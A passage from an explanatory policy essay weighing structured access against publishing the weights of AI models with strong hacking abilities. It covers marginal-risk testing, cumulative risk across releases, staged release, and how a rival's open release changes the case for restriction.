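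Governments are the hardest users to judge when deciding who counts as a defender, because many that need protection also hack their rivals. OpenAI's first Astra testers included the US government. NATO's cyber defence centre used Daybreak in an exercise where participants built AI agents for "cyber operations". Such training helps people recognise attacks but also teaches them to carry them out. A developer that sees the requests can refuse to help with a particular operation, but no outsider can check whether it refuses.

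OpenAI declined to name the organisations with early access to Astra, so outsiders also can't tell whether it chose them for their importance or as promising customers. Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI companies. He suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules, much as the law sets the minimum age for buying alcohol. The June order shows that public control can also be crude. It restricted access by nationality, which excluded an allied country's hospital but not an American fraudster.

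### Publishing the weights

The debate over open weights often turns on what to compare a new model with. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a test of marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds to what existing tools already allow. The analyst has to:

1. identify the threat, including who would attack and how;
2. estimate the risk that exists without open models;
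3. describe the defences that already exist;
4. show how much the open model adds to the risk;
5. consider how easily society could defend against the addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that most research on misuse left out some of these steps. The trial with 153 novices did measure what models add beyond the internet alone. Anthropic used the same reasoning to defend Fable 5 when it compared the bypass with what weaker models could do.

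Comparing a new open model with those already available guards well against exaggerating its danger, but the result depends on which models are used for comparison. If each new model adds 5% to the danger of the one before, and regulators accept 5% as small, the danger grows by 63% after ten releases, though every release passed the test. Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning about gpt-oss. Comparing each model with those available on a fixed date, as well as with its latest rival, would show the accumulated change.

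Under the test, nearly all the blame also falls on whoever publishes first. Once one company has released weights at a certain level of hacking ability, a second model at that level adds little beyond some convenience or a lower price. Its developer and every later one can truthfully call the marginal risk small. The first release at each level therefore needs the most scrutiny.

**The case for openness.** Researchers can examine an open model's internals without asking permission. Shevlane thought hosted services could support some of this research, for instance by running an outside scientist's analysis and returning the results, but the developer would still decide which studies to allow. Open weights also let small companies compete using models they couldn't afford to train, and let defenders do security work without a provider refusing their requests. Some security researchers told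 TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed.

The Fable 5 suspension is the strongest evidence for the value of independence. Customers around the world lost access to the model on a Friday evening because of a dispute between one company and one government. A bank or ministry running an open-weight model on its own computers would not have been affected.

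Shevlane doubted that wider access necessarily spreads power, because someone who downloads a model can use it but has no say over how others use it. He also compared AI to handcuffs, which help the police most even when anyone can buy them, because only the police may make arrests. An employer, for example, can use AI to watch its staff, who can't demand to watch the employer in return. This is a fair warning against equating openness with democracy, but it doesn't address the concern of a company that only wants a model nobody can cut off.

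The main objections to publishing a model's weights are that nobody can recall them or monitor downloaded copies. The developer therefore has no request logs that could reveal an attack in advance or help the police afterwards.

Developers can also prevent some harm with little loss of openness by hosting a new model for several months, looking for misuse, and publishing the weights later. Small developers may lack the staff and computers for this. Shevlane proposed a shared hub that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who could use which abilities. This would help poorly equipped developers for whom publishing the weights is the cheapest way to release a model.

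### When a rival publishes anyway

Restraint by one company does little to keep an ability out of circulation permanently. If ten developers each have an independent 20% chance of publishing a model with some dangerous ability, the chance that at least one does so is 89%. If one of the ten rules out publishing, the chance falls only to 87%.

Restricting access is more effective while only one developer has the ability, because nobody else can get it unless that developer releases it or loses control of it. Anthropic said in June that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Holding the model back for those months gives defenders time to prepare, called an adaptation buffer, and any flaw they repair in that time stays repaired whichever model an attacker uses later. Restriction also gives competitors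 fewer of the model's answers to copy, so it may delay the release of rival models.

Of the 530 flaws that Anthropic had reported, maintainers had repaired 75 by 22 May, and those repairs were a lasting gain. The other 455 were still unrepaired, as far as Anthropic knew, and a capable open model could help attackers find them. Funding maintainers may therefore achieve more than giving access to another hundred companies, which will find still more flaws.

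Once a rival has published an equally capable open model, restrictions on the original mainly inconvenience defenders, since attackers can use the rival's. The developer then has good reason to relax its checks accordingly but keep monitoring use, because some criminals will still choose a hosted model for its convenience. It can still restrict abilities that the open model lacks. For example, GLM-5.3 nearly matched the best closed models at finding flaws but trailed them at building attacks, which left the case for restricting flaw-finding much weaker than the case for restricting attack-building.

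Biological threats have fewer quick fixes than software flaws. A software company can patch millions of computers overnight, while a vaccine takes months or years to develop, test and distribute. A six-month delay is too short for most of that work, though it could be long enough to make suppliers check orders for dangerous genetic material.
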